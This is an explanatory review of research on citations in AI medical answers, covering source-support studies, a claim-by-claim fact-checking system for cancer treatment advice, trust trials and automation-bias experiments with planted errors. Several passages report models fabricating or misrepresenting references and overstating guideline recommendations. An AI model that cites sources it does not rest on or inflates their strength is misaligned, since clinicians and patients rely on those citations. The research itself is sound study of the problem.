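Some AI answers cite no sources. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected the AI Overviews that Google displays above its search results for 3,481 medical questions. Most cited several sources, but 327 cited none. Citations were missing from 4.2% of the overviews for simple questions and 10.6% of those for complex ones, where a reader would probably most want them.

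A model can also cite a real article that is the wrong source for a claim. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), researchers took 659 clinical claims from published texts, removed the citations, and asked models to suggest ten sources for each claim. OpenAI's o3 listed the original source for 27% of the claims, and a system that could search a database of clinical papers listed it for 54%. These figures probably understate how often the suggestions were useful, since another article might support the same claim equally well.

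### Do the sources support the claims?

The best-known test of whether citations support a model's answers is SourceCheckup, an automated method introduced in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024; published in Nature Communications in 2025). It generates medical questions, collects a model's answers and has a language model judge whether the cited sources support each statement. Its judgments agreed with the consensus of three American physicians 88% of the time.

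The most advanced system in the original test was GPT-4 with retrieval-augmented generation. In a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the researchers report that 30% of its statements were unsupported and that nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. These figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster. If they were scattered at random, only about 17% of answers with five statements would have none (0.7⁵), but slightly more than half of the system's answers had none. A doctor who finds one bad citation in an answer therefore has reason to distrust the others.

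In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 scored at least as well as senior trainees on a 2024 American exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented. The problem persisted in answers that were correct and soundly reasoned.

A second widely quoted figure, that sources support only 60% to 65% of what models write, comes from *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026). In that study, GPT-3.5 (January 2024), o3-mini (January 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025) assessed the risk of bias in 97 clinical trials by answering questions such as whether the trial had concealed which treatment the next patient would get. For each answer, a keyword search pulled five passages from the trial report, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported the model's answer and explanation. The study didn't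 test citations or treatment advice.

GPT-5 had the highest average support, 64.3%, though the three models were close. On the overall verdict for each trial, it always agreed with the human reviewers on the direction of the risk, but the passages supported its verdict in only about 63% of cases. So an AI can reach the right verdict for reasons that a reader can't find in the source. Some of the gap may also come from the search missing relevant passages, because the support rate rose steadily as Liang and colleagues gave the judge more of them. A doctor with five minutes to check a 20-page trial report would also have trouble finding the supporting passages.

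For newer models, the most detailed results are from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 14 models sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with 222 questions that the guidelines could answer. Each model had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim, so that a reader could check the claim without opening anything. Software checked that the quotations were genuine, and a language model judged whether they supported the whole claim. Six of the models show the range:

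| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims fully supported after a search for better passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

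Most models now quote accurately, but the quotations often cover only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5's 37.1% consists almost entirely of such partly supported claims. Only 2 of its 645 claims with quotations had no support at all, and none contradicted its source. In a typical case, it recommended discussing 81 mg of daily aspirin with a pregnant patient, starting at 12 weeks, to lower her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but didn't mention 12 weeks. A hurried doctor would probably see a matching quotation and not notice that nothing on the screen supports the starting date.

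Forty of Claude Opus 5's claims were faulty because they stated a recommendation more strongly than the guideline does, much like "strictly contraindicated" in the adenosine case.

The last column of the table shows that the missing evidence was usually in the sections the model had already read. Longer sentences explain part of the difference between models. Most models improved when Zhang and colleagues told them explicitly that the quotations must support every point. The fault therefore looks fairly easy to reduce, but the researchers describe their test as close to a best case, because the answer to every question was in the documents. They also stress that a fully supported claim can still be wrong, for example if the guideline is out of date.

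These studies can't be compared to show whether citations are improving, because their tests differ and a model will score worse on a stricter one. SourceCheckup compared statements with the sources a model cited, Liang and colleagues searched whole trial reports, and Zhang and colleagues accepted only the quoted words as support.

### Does the conclusion follow for this patient?

The recommendation in an AI answer can be wrong even when every citation is real and every sentence is defensible. Ashoo notes that relatively little direct evidence shows how well physicians catch this kind of error.

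*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies published between 2024 and 2026, found that OpenEvidence avoided fabricated citations and did best on structured questions that guidelines cover. Its accuracy varied in complex cases, and the review lists errors of interpretation despite accurate citations among its limitations. The platform also tended to reinforce clinicians' existing decisions rather than change them.

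The right advice for a patient can depend on where the patient lives. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries, including Kenya, Uruguay and Oman, ran standard searches on ten common conditions in OpenEvidence. They rated 88% of the results as completely or almost entirely accurate, but gave lower marks for argument and evidence (75%). Results from searches made in the United States matched management guidelines better than results from searches made elsewhere. An accurate citation of an American guideline is of limited use to a doctor whose clinic doesn't stock the drug it recommends. The percentages are rough because there were only 80 ratings and the raters also wrote the paper.

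### Do doctors open the sources?

OpenEvidence would be the best place to find out whether citations support the answers and whether doctors open them, because so many doctors use it. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) reports that the company told NBC News its users include about 650,000 American physicians, roughly two-thirds of the total, and that they consulted it in nearly 27 million patient encounters in April 2026. The service is free to clinicians and makes money from drug and device advertising. A Gizmodo writer, who is not a doctor, found that its long, extensively cited answers looked trustworthy, at least superficially.

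There seem to be no public data on how often those physicians open a source. The company could presumably collect such data easily by counting clicks on its links.

Indirect evidence suggests that doctors can't open many of the cited sources. Lotan and colleagues counted 4,979 citations, or about 33 per prompt. A doctor who spent 30 seconds on each, which is hardly enough to find the relevant passage, would need more than 15 minutes to look at them all.

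Doctors can also judge a source more quickly by its name. *Assessing How Healthcare Providers Find Information* surveyed 124 healthcare providers about how they look up treatments, mostly in conventional reference tools. Only a third said they critically appraised the evidence in the traditional way, and physicians often judged a resource by its reputation. That is sensible for a textbook, whose editors have checked that the text reflects the evidence, but it works badly for an AI answer, because the AI can misread an article from a reputable journal. Most of the references in the OpenEvidence study were recent and from high-impact journals, so most would pass a check based on reputation.

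The closest we have to a direct measurement of whether doctors open citations comes from a study of the public. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online, who were not selected for being clinicians, and let each ask a chatbot ten questions on any subject. Participants who saw citations checked them for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and more than half never checked any. The 9.8% figure overstates how often people read a source, because moving the mouse over a citation to reveal its web address counted as checking it.

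Physicians treating a patient have more reason to check citations than people paid two dollars to ask idle questions, but they also have less time. It isn't obvious whether the added reason or the lack of time matters more.

### Citations raise trust, even when nobody reads them

In the same experiment, Ding and colleagues tested how citations affect trust. They randomly assigned participants to see answers with zero, one or five citations. Some of those who saw citations got random ones taken from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

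Citations raised trust, and one citation raised it as much as five did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. The effect of random citations disappeared when participants checked them. Those answers received an average rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants who checked citations generally gave lower trust ratings. The researchers treat this as support for a philosophical account of trust as "anti-monitoring", in which trusting someone means feeling no need to supervise them. On this account, people check an answer because they doubt it. Checking could also lower trust directly, when the cited web address turns out to be irrelevant, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, citations that raise trust may make people less likely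 to check them.

Physicians respond to citations too. Yan and colleagues, whose study supplied the adenosine case, had three American physicians compare o3's reasoning with and without tools on 315 cases, each with an image and a single reference answer. With tools, the model could search the literature, examine parts of an image and run clinical calculators, and its written reasoning showed these steps.

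The physicians preferred the reasoning of the tool-using version in 265 cases (84.1%). The preference was strongest for treatment (89.6%) and weakest for diagnosis (79.1%). From the physicians' notes and the record of which tools the model had used, Yan and colleagues identified a main reason for each preference:

| Main reason for preferring the tool-using version | Cases |
|---|---|
| Cited literature or guidelines | 119 (44.9%) |
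| Pointed to the relevant part of the image | 69 (26.0%) |
| Corrected its own mistake | 66 (24.9%) |
| Used a clinical calculator | 11 (4.2%) |

Citations may come first in this list partly because the model searched the literature more often than it used a calculator, and the table doesn't adjust for how often each behaviour occurred.

When physicians ranked the final answers, which also included those of an older model, GPT-4o, they put the tool-using version first in 154 cases, but its answer was wrong in 49 of them (32%). Their preference for its reasoning is more worrying. They preferred its reasoning in 265 of the 315 cases, but the model was right in only about 110, so at least 155 of the pieces of reasoning they preferred must have led to a wrong answer. The physicians were choosing the better of two and may not have believed the reasoning they chose, but the searches and citations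 evidently made many wrong answers seem well reasoned.

We can't tell from the experiment whether seeing the tools and sources made physicians trust the AI, because the tools also changed the answers. The version with tools was right 34.9% of the time, while the reported figures imply about 22% for the version without them. Physicians may simply have recognised better reasoning. To test the effect of seeing the searches and sources, researchers would have to give all the physicians the same answers from the version with tools and show the searches and sources to only half of them.

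Yan and colleagues told physicians that willingness to rely on an answer included being ready to adopt its recommendation without extensive cross-checking in the literature. A high ranking therefore partly meant that the physician did not expect to check the answer extensively.

Physicians sometimes noticed when sources were misused. In 15 of the 50 cases where they did not prefer the tool-using version's reasoning, the main reason was that it had found relevant literature but misapplied it.

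### When physicians have to read the cited passages

If doctors don't open sources, the cited passages can be shown to them with the answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that did this with 46 physicians who treat skin disease. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with the passages it had cited, and could change their own. Before deciding, they had to rate whether each passage contained enough information to support the AI's answer. Software highlighted the relevant sentences, and the study hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that reputation couldn't influence the ratings.

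Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician got worse. The AI was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found at least one supportive passage, compared with 65.8% when they found none.

The trouble appears when physicians and the AI disagreed:

| | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
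| AI wrong, physician right at first: gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When no cited passage seemed to support the AI's advice, physicians were very good at rejecting wrong advice, but they also rejected a lot of good advice. When a passage did seem supportive, they adopted 77% of the AI's right answers, but gave up their own right answer 65% of the time when the AI was wrong. They were judging the advice by the passage, and could hardly tell good advice from bad once the passage looked convincing.

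Chanda and colleagues think the dangerous passages are those that are about the right disease or drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question. The aspirin quotation was similar, since it matched the claim in everything except the starting date.

Physicians were still usually right to follow a supported answer. In the disagreements in the first column, the AI was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. By deferring to the AI, physicians gained 93 correct answers and lost 15.

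The 65% is uncertain because it rests on 23 decisions, and the confidence interval for the share who kept their answer runs from 17% to 53%. It's also unclear whether supportive passages caused physicians to change their minds. The passages weren't assigned at random, and physicians rated them after seeing the AI's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer might have rated the passage more generously as a result. The study also had no group that saw the AI's answers without citations, so it can't show whether physicians would have resisted the same wrong answers better without them.

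## The oncology trial of claim-by-claim checking

Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether a cited passage supported an AI's whole answer. Atomic fact-checking splits that judgement into one for each claim. Researchers in Munich built a version for cancer treatment, and a 2026 trial by an overlapping group tested how much clinicians trust advice presented this way.

### How the software checks an answer

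Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, define an atomic fact as the smallest piece of an answer that makes sense by itself and that someone could verify. Their example is "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer". (Trastuzumab is an antibody that targets HER2, a protein that some tumours carry in large amounts.)

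Before anyone asks a question, the software cuts guidelines on prostate and breast cancer into overlapping passages of a few hundred words. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which lets it find the passages closest in meaning to any new piece of text. It then handles a doctor's question in five steps:

1. The software retrieves the seven passages closest to the question, and a language model drafts an answer from them.
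2. The model splits the draft into single claims, typically about seven.
3. For each claim, the software retrieves seven passages again, and the model marks the claim true or false.
4. The model rewrites each false claim and checks it again, for up to three rounds.
5. The model rewrites the full answer to include the corrections.

Finally, the model picks the passage that best matches each claim, so that a doctor can see the two together.

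The first step is ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. The third step searches separately for each claim, which worked better than reusing the passages from the first step. That makes sense because a search on a broad treatment question may return nothing about how long to give a particular drug.

The model also accepts the doctor's question as evidence. Otherwise it would mark "the patient is 52" as false, since no guideline mentions her. The drawback is that the software will accept any mistake the doctor makes in describing the patient. (Other systems check claims against the patient's own records.)

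In the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the answers, judged the claims and rewrote them. A gap in its training that causes an error in the draft could therefore also make it miss that error in step three. Vladika and colleagues acknowledge that errors can carry over from one step to the next.

### One answer from draft to display

Here is an invented case built around the trastuzumab claim. A doctor asks about drug treatment for a 52-year-old woman who has had surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, which had spread to two lymph nodes. The model drafts this answer:

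*As this patient's cancer is HER2-positive, trastuzumab is indicated. Give it for six months, and measure her heart function before starting.*

The software splits the draft into four claims and looks for evidence on each one.

| Claim in the draft | Evidence (invented) | Verdict | Claim in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's cancer is HER2-positive | The doctor's question | True | Unchanged |
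| Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer | Guideline: offer trastuzumab to patients with HER2-positive tumours | True | Unchanged |
| Trastuzumab treatment after surgery lasts six months | Guideline: continue trastuzumab for one year | False | Trastuzumab treatment after surgery lasts one year |
| Heart function should be measured before treatment | Guideline: assess heart function before and during treatment | True | Unchanged |

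The model rewrites the third claim, checks the revision against new passages and accepts it. The doctor reads that treatment lasts a year and sees the sentence from the guideline next to it.

If the model instead wrongly approves "six months", the doctor can still see that the two durations disagree, as long as the right passage is on the screen. This is the main argument for showing her the evidence as well as a corrected answer.

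The fourth claim is true but incomplete, because the guideline also calls for heart checks during treatment. The draft also leaves out chemotherapy, which doctors usually give with trastuzumab after surgery. The table doesn't show this omission because it has rows only for claims the draft makes, and the same problem arose with the asthma left out of the adenosine answer.

Splitting can also introduce errors. If the draft had advised trastuzumab "provided that her heart function is normal", the model might have extracted "trastuzumab is indicated" as a separate claim. A guideline would support that claim, but the condition would be lost.

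### How many errors it caught

Vladika and colleagues tested the software on 215 questions and had people with medical training judge the results. In the table, "tumour board" means a meeting where specialists from several fields agree on a cancer patient's treatment.

| Questions | Wrong claims that the software flagged | Flagged claims that were really wrong | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
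|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the prompts (50) | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer, new questions (60) | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real tumour board cases (40) | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology (65) | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

On every set, the software improved more answers than it made worse. However, the 78% in the first row comes from the questions the researchers used to refine their prompts. On the other three sets, the software let through about half of the wrong claims.

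Most answers to the simpler questions didn't change because wrong claims were rare. On the new cancer questions, the software left 88% of answers unchanged. Tumour board cases have no ready-made answer in a guideline, so their drafts needed more correction.

The paper's abstract gives a hallucination detection rate of up to 80%, which MedGemma, a medical model from Google, achieved on the questions used for tuning. With GPT-4o, the rate was 50% on those questions, 38% on the new cancer questions and 25% on the tumour board cases. These percentages are based on only a handful of hallucinated claims. Hallucinations made up about 2% of the 404 claims in the new cancer answers, so 38% probably means that three out of eight were detected.

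Vladika and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt made the software catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. With no examples, GPT-4o flagged 44% of wrong claims, and 95% of its flags were right. With four, it flagged 78%, but only 61% of its flags were right. The researchers preferred to catch more errors, reasoning that the rewriting step could dismiss false alarms. This mostly worked, although in the tumour board cases the software turned 17% of the correct claims it had flagged into false ones.

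The 50% improvement on tumour board cases is the most encouraging result but also the least secure. One researcher, Annika Domres, who also helped run the experiments, judged those answers under supervision. A stronger panel would have been four physicians who didn't know the software's verdicts or each other's ratings, as was used for the new cancer questions. The study's preprint, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact Checking* (2025), reports a 40% improvement across 80 tumour board cases, instead of 50% across 40. Both versions list 519 claims, so one of them probably contains a counting error.

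The figures for the tuning questions also changed. In an early conference report, *Development and Validation of a Fact-Checking Algorithm to Enhance the Explainability*, Domres, Vladika and colleagues found that 42% of answers improved and 2% got worse, compared with 20% and 8% in the final paper. The set grew from 40 questions to 50, which isn't enough to explain the drop in improved answers. Judging which answer is better is partly a matter of opinion, and the raters or their criteria may have changed.

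Automated scoring showed less benefit. GPT-4.1 graded GPT-4o's answers to the tuning questions before and after fact-checking on seven qualities, including correctness and potential harm, and none of the average scores rose. On a separate benchmark that tests whether answers follow medical guidelines, all 16 models scored significantly higher with fact-checking, but the gains were often small. GPT-4o's score rose from 25.4 to 26.5, and that of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, rose from 20.2 to 24.6.

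Vladika and colleagues also compared the method with self-refine, in which a model criticises its own answer and revises it. Self-refine raised GPT-4o's score to 28.3, significantly more than fact-checking did. For three recent Gemini models, the two methods did about equally well. Fact-checking also uses around ten times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as drafting the answer alone, which makes it slower and more expensive. If a hospital only wants better answers from a strong model, self-refine may be enough. But only fact-checking gives the doctor a list of claims to check, with a passage for each.

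The value of that list depends on whether the passages are the right ones. The software's first choice of passage for a claim was correct 75% of the time, and its top three choices included the correct passage 91.9% of the time. If the display showed only the first choice, an answer with seven claims would therefore have one or two incorrect passages on average. If the mismatches were independent, about 13% of such answers would have the right passage beside every claim (0.75⁷). Showing three passages per claim would raise this to about 55%, but would give the doctor 21 passages to read.

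### The trial

*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings of AI recommendations for cancer treatment. Presenting a recommendation as separate claims linked to guidelines had a large effect on trust (Cohen's d = 0.94). The share of clinicians expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. Conventional transparency methods also raised trust above the baseline, but by less (d = 0.25 to 0.50).

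Six of the trial's 11 authors also worked on the method, including Jan Peeken, who wrote its prompts and examples. Vladika and colleagues now cite the trial as evidence that clinicians trust recommendations presented this way. That is reasonable, but the two papers come largely from the same people, who had an interest in the method doing well. A trial run by another group would be very useful.

Adams and colleagues leave out of their abstract most of the details needed to interpret these numbers:

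- how many displays they compared, and what the conventional ones contained
- whether each clinician saw one display or several
- which cases they used, and whether any recommendations were wrong
- the trust scale, and the score that counted as "expressing trust"
- whether the effect differed by specialty or seniority.

The trial's 7,476 ratings average exactly 21 for each of the 356 clinicians, so each clinician probably gave 21. They might have rated 21 recommendations once each, or seven recommendations on three questions. The number of clinicians is a better guide to the trial's size than the number of ratings, because a trusting clinician will tend to give high ratings all 21 times.

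Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the main result. If Adams and colleagues used four displays and showed each clinician only one, there would be 89 clinicians per display. With each clinician treated as a single observation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.94 would then run from roughly 0.6 to 1.25.

If each clinician saw several displays, the estimate would be more precise, but the ratings could be biased. A clinician who sees a bare recommendation, then one with a short rationale, then one with a guideline passage for every claim can easily guess which display the researchers expect to do best, and may rate it higher for that reason.

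### How large the effect is

One way to understand a Cohen's d is to draw one rating at random from each of two displays and ask how often the first is higher. If both sets of ratings follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the difference between the two draws averages d standard deviations and has a standard deviation of √2. This gives:

chance that the first rating is higher = Φ(d / √2)

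where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. For d = 0.94, the formula gives Φ(0.66), or about 75%. With no effect at all, it would be 50%.

The same assumptions give the share of clinicians who would express trust at each effect size, if 26.9% do so at baseline.

| Display | Cohen's d | Chance of beating a baseline rating | Expected share expressing trust |
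|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 50% | 26.9% |
| Conventional, smallest effect | 0.25 | 57% | 36% |
| Conventional, largest effect | 0.50 | 64% | 45% |
| Claim-by-claim checking | 0.94 | 75% | 63% |

The expected 63% is close to the 66.5% that Adams and colleagues report, so their two headline figures fit together.

The comparison in the table is valid only if the 0.94 was measured from the same baseline as the conventional displays, and the abstract is ambiguous about this. If it was, claim-by-claim checking beats the best conventional display by 0.44 standard deviations, not 0.94. A randomly chosen rating of claim-by-claim checking would then be higher than a randomly chosen rating of that display about 62% of the time. That gain is still useful, and it is more relevant to a hospital than the 0.94 because many clinical chatbots already provide explanations or citations.

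The conventional effects are consistent with other research. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 non-clinicians rated visualisations of how an AI model works, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised average trust from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale (d ≈ 0.27).

The blood-ordering experiment found an effect larger than the 2026 trial's 0.94. Residents' trust rose by about 1.25 standard deviations when they saw a chart and a clinical explanation instead of the AI's result alone. The two numbers may not be comparable, since a score that adds up several questions contains less random noise than a single rating and so tends to produce a larger d. Still, the 2026 trial doesn't show that only claim-by-claim checking can raise trust this much.

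Adams and colleagues describe the conventional results as a dose-response gradient, presumably because trust rose as they gave clinicians more information. Added detail didn't raise trust in the breast scan experiment, perhaps because the detail was unfamiliar, whereas oncologists already use and respect guidelines.

Only about a quarter of clinicians expressed trust at baseline, although the hospital doctors in the consultation study rated AI advice as highly as advice from specialists. A careful doctor may be right to put little trust in a cancer treatment recommendation that comes without reasons or sources. Such a recommendation also leaves more room for improvement than an answer from a product that doctors already use.

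### Better answers or a better display

Step four of the method changes the answer, so a fact-checked recommendation may be more accurate than the draft. If clinicians in the trial saw corrected recommendations with the claim-by-claim display and uncorrected ones without it, some of the extra trust could reflect better advice. The trial could isolate the display's effect only if every clinician saw the same recommendations, and Adams and colleagues don't say in the abstract whether that was the case.

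A smaller study shows how the two can be confused. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that cites sources within its answers and previews their text. Thirty urologists assessed both on ten urological cancer cases.

| Quality assessed | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 73% | 50% |
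| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Verifiable sources | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also trusted UroBot more than ChatGPT. Its references were far easier to use because they led to the right subsection and page of a guideline, while 83% of ChatGPT's citations named no specific section. But UroBot's recommendations were also correct more often, which alone could explain the greater trust. The study supports the combination of retrieval, references and previews, but it doesn't show how much the previews contributed.

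However, the urologists judged correctness as well as trust, and they put more trust in the system they found more accurate. This is some evidence that their trust wasn't based on appearance alone, although a visible source may also have made them more willing to call a recommendation correct.

### Did clinicians read the evidence?

Claim-by-claim checking could raise trust in two ways. A clinician might compare the claims with the guidelines and trust the recommendation because they match. Or she might trust it because every claim has a source and she assumes they could all be checked, without checking any herself.

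Adams and colleagues report in their abstract that the claims were linked to guidelines, but not whether clinicians followed the links or how long they spent on each recommendation. In an earlier experiment by Ding and colleagues, members of the public rarely checked citations, and even random citations raised their trust. The clinicians may not have read many guidelines either, since each gave 21 ratings and no patient was waiting for the result.

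A list of short claims might also look more careful than a paragraph, whatever the sources contain, and raise trust by its appearance alone.

An experiment could separate these explanations by showing clinicians the same recommendation in three forms. One group would see it split into claims with the correct passages, another would see the claims with passages from the wrong part of the guideline, and a third would see the claims alone. If trust were about equally high in all three groups, the layout would account for most of it. If the second group trusted the recommendation least, clinicians must have been reading the passages. Recording clicks or eye movements would help confirm that.

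A doctor who has checked 50 of a system's claims and found them all sound can reasonably trust the next one without checking it, and she may still value being able to look up a claim that surprises her. But clinicians in a trial have no such history with the system unless the early cases provide it.

### Would trust have fallen for a wrong recommendation?

Adams and colleagues don't mention wrong recommendations in the abstract, and their main result is a single average. If all the recommendations were right, the rise in trust was desirable, but the trial didn't test whether checking protects anyone from bad advice. If some were wrong, the average could combine very different outcomes.

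In this simplified example, 80 of 100 recommendations are right and 20 are wrong. Trust is 25% before and 65% after, rounded from the trial's figures, and clinicians follow the advice they trust and reject the rest.

| | Right advice trusted | Wrong advice trusted | Overall trust | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 25% | 35 |
| Display raises trust in all advice equally | 52 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 65% | 59 |
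| Display helps clinicians tell right from wrong | 63 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 65% | 81 |

Even the undiscriminating display raises the number of appropriate responses from 35 to 59, because clinicians start out rejecting so much good advice. When baseline trust is this low, under-reliance is the bigger problem, and almost anything that raises trust in a fairly accurate AI will help on average. But the display also increases the number of wrong recommendations clinicians follow, from 5 to 13, and in oncology one of those could mean the wrong drug or a dangerous dose.

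The risk is realistic even for doctors who know that AI makes mistakes. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which physicians with 20 hours of AI literacy training scored lower on diagnostic reasoning when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors. Showing the evidence beside each claim should make such errors easier to notice, but overall trust could have risen from 25% to 65% whether or not it did.

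## Whether clinicians catch the errors when they can check

Medical regulators expect doctors to catch an AI's mistakes. A 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American boards that license doctors, holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" (quoted in Ashoo). This protects patients only if doctors notice when the advice is wrong. Several research groups have given clinicians material that contained errors and measured how many they missed. Some clinicians had only the text, some could consult reference works, and some saw the evidence on the same screen as the advice.

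### Finding errors by reading

Junior clinicians had the lowest detection rate in a study published in npj Digital Medicine in September 2026, in which they worked through simulated encounters using information from GPT-4o. Ashoo reports that they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations and that 13% of the clinicians found none.

The 13% of clinicians who missed every hallucination may have been unlucky rather than unusually careless. If each clinician had a 15.8% chance of spotting any one hallucination and faced twelve, about 13% would miss them all (0.842¹²).

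The clinicians were no better at catching errors when the clinical stakes were higher. This is more worrying, because human review of AI output would be reasonably safe if doctors checked the dangerous statements closely and skimmed only the harmless ones. A wrong dose in a fluent sentence looks much like a right one, so a doctor who checks only what seems odd can miss it, however dangerous it is.

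Ashoo cautions that the result may not apply to experienced doctors. Ashoo also does not say whether the clinicians could look anything up or how often they flagged true statements. A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, because someone who flagged every sentence would detect every error.

*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a survey of twenty physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. Each physician read four research abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the rest made false claims with plausible explanations. The physicians said they would act on 23 of the 40 false abstracts they read. They said the same of 31 of the 40 accurate ones, and the other nine were false alarms.

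So the abstracts they would act on were accurate 57% of the time (31 of 54), while picking at random would have given 50%. With only 80 ratings, the difference could be due to chance. The physicians gave higher scores for accuracy, precision and structure to the abstracts they would act on, but accurate and false abstracts received nearly the same scores. They were following their impressions consistently, and the impressions had little to do with the truth. (Wrong answers made a similarly good impression on many of the physicians in the study by Yan and colleagues.)

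Yesil doesn't say whether the physicians could search. To catch an error, they would have had to look up the claim itself. GPT-5 had written the accurate abstracts too, so finding that an abstract matched no real paper wouldn't have helped them.

Specialists did better at finding errors in medical records. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports on a study by Peter May and colleagues, who planted errors, such as wrong chemotherapy regimens and inconsistent laboratory values, in simulated discharge summaries for cancer patients.

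| Reader | Planted errors detected |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% |
| o4-mini-high | 87.8% |
| Oncology specialists (average) | 47.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, run locally | 35.6% |

These were errors in a patient's record, not in AI advice, and a reader can find many such errors by noticing that two parts of the record disagree. The record therefore probably contained much of the evidence the specialists needed, but they still missed more than half of the errors. Evidence is evidently much less useful when it is somewhere in a long text than when it is next to the claim it contradicts.

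Vladika and colleagues' fact-checking software let through about half of the wrong claims when it checked AI answers to new questions, which is a reason to doubt the table's suggestion that a good model could take over the checking. Errors that researchers plant may be easier for software to find than a language model's own, because planted errors often clash with the text around them. A model usually writes sentences that fit its mistake, and a second model may share the gap in knowledge that caused it. Targeted Oncology also lists false positives as a remaining concern, but gives no rate.

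### With reference works within reach

A randomised trial in Pakistan, published in NEJM AI in 2026, tested physicians who could look things up. Its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each one.

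Half of the physicians received all six recommendations unaltered. The other half received them with deliberate errors in three. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
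|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

*Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) gives the marking scheme for the reasoning score, which was the main outcome. Physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing findings that supported or opposed each one, and choosing sensible next steps. A physician who adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis could still earn many of those points, which may be why this score fell less than the accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis.

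Both averages understate the effect of bad advice, because half of the advice in the group exposed to errors was sound. If these physicians did as well as the control group on the three sound cases, with 90.5% of first-choice diagnoses correct, they must have been right on about 62% of the flawed cases to average 76.1% over all six. That is a drop of 29 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those who read them, the drop among readers was about 41 points.

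Both groups also had what the AEA RCT Registry calls conventional diagnostic resources, and with twelve and a half minutes per case, they had some time to use them. The trial's published summaries report how many physicians consulted ChatGPT, but not how many consulted anything else. The physicians who got the flawed cases wrong may have looked up the AI's claims and been persuaded anyway, or they may never have looked. This difference matters for judging a verification interface, because putting evidence on the screen helps people who don't look things up but does less for people who look and misread what they find.

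In this trial, AI training and access to standard resources together weren't enough to protect physicians from automation bias. Ashoo writes that they made no difference, but the trial can't show that, because every physician had both. Physicians with neither might have done even worse.

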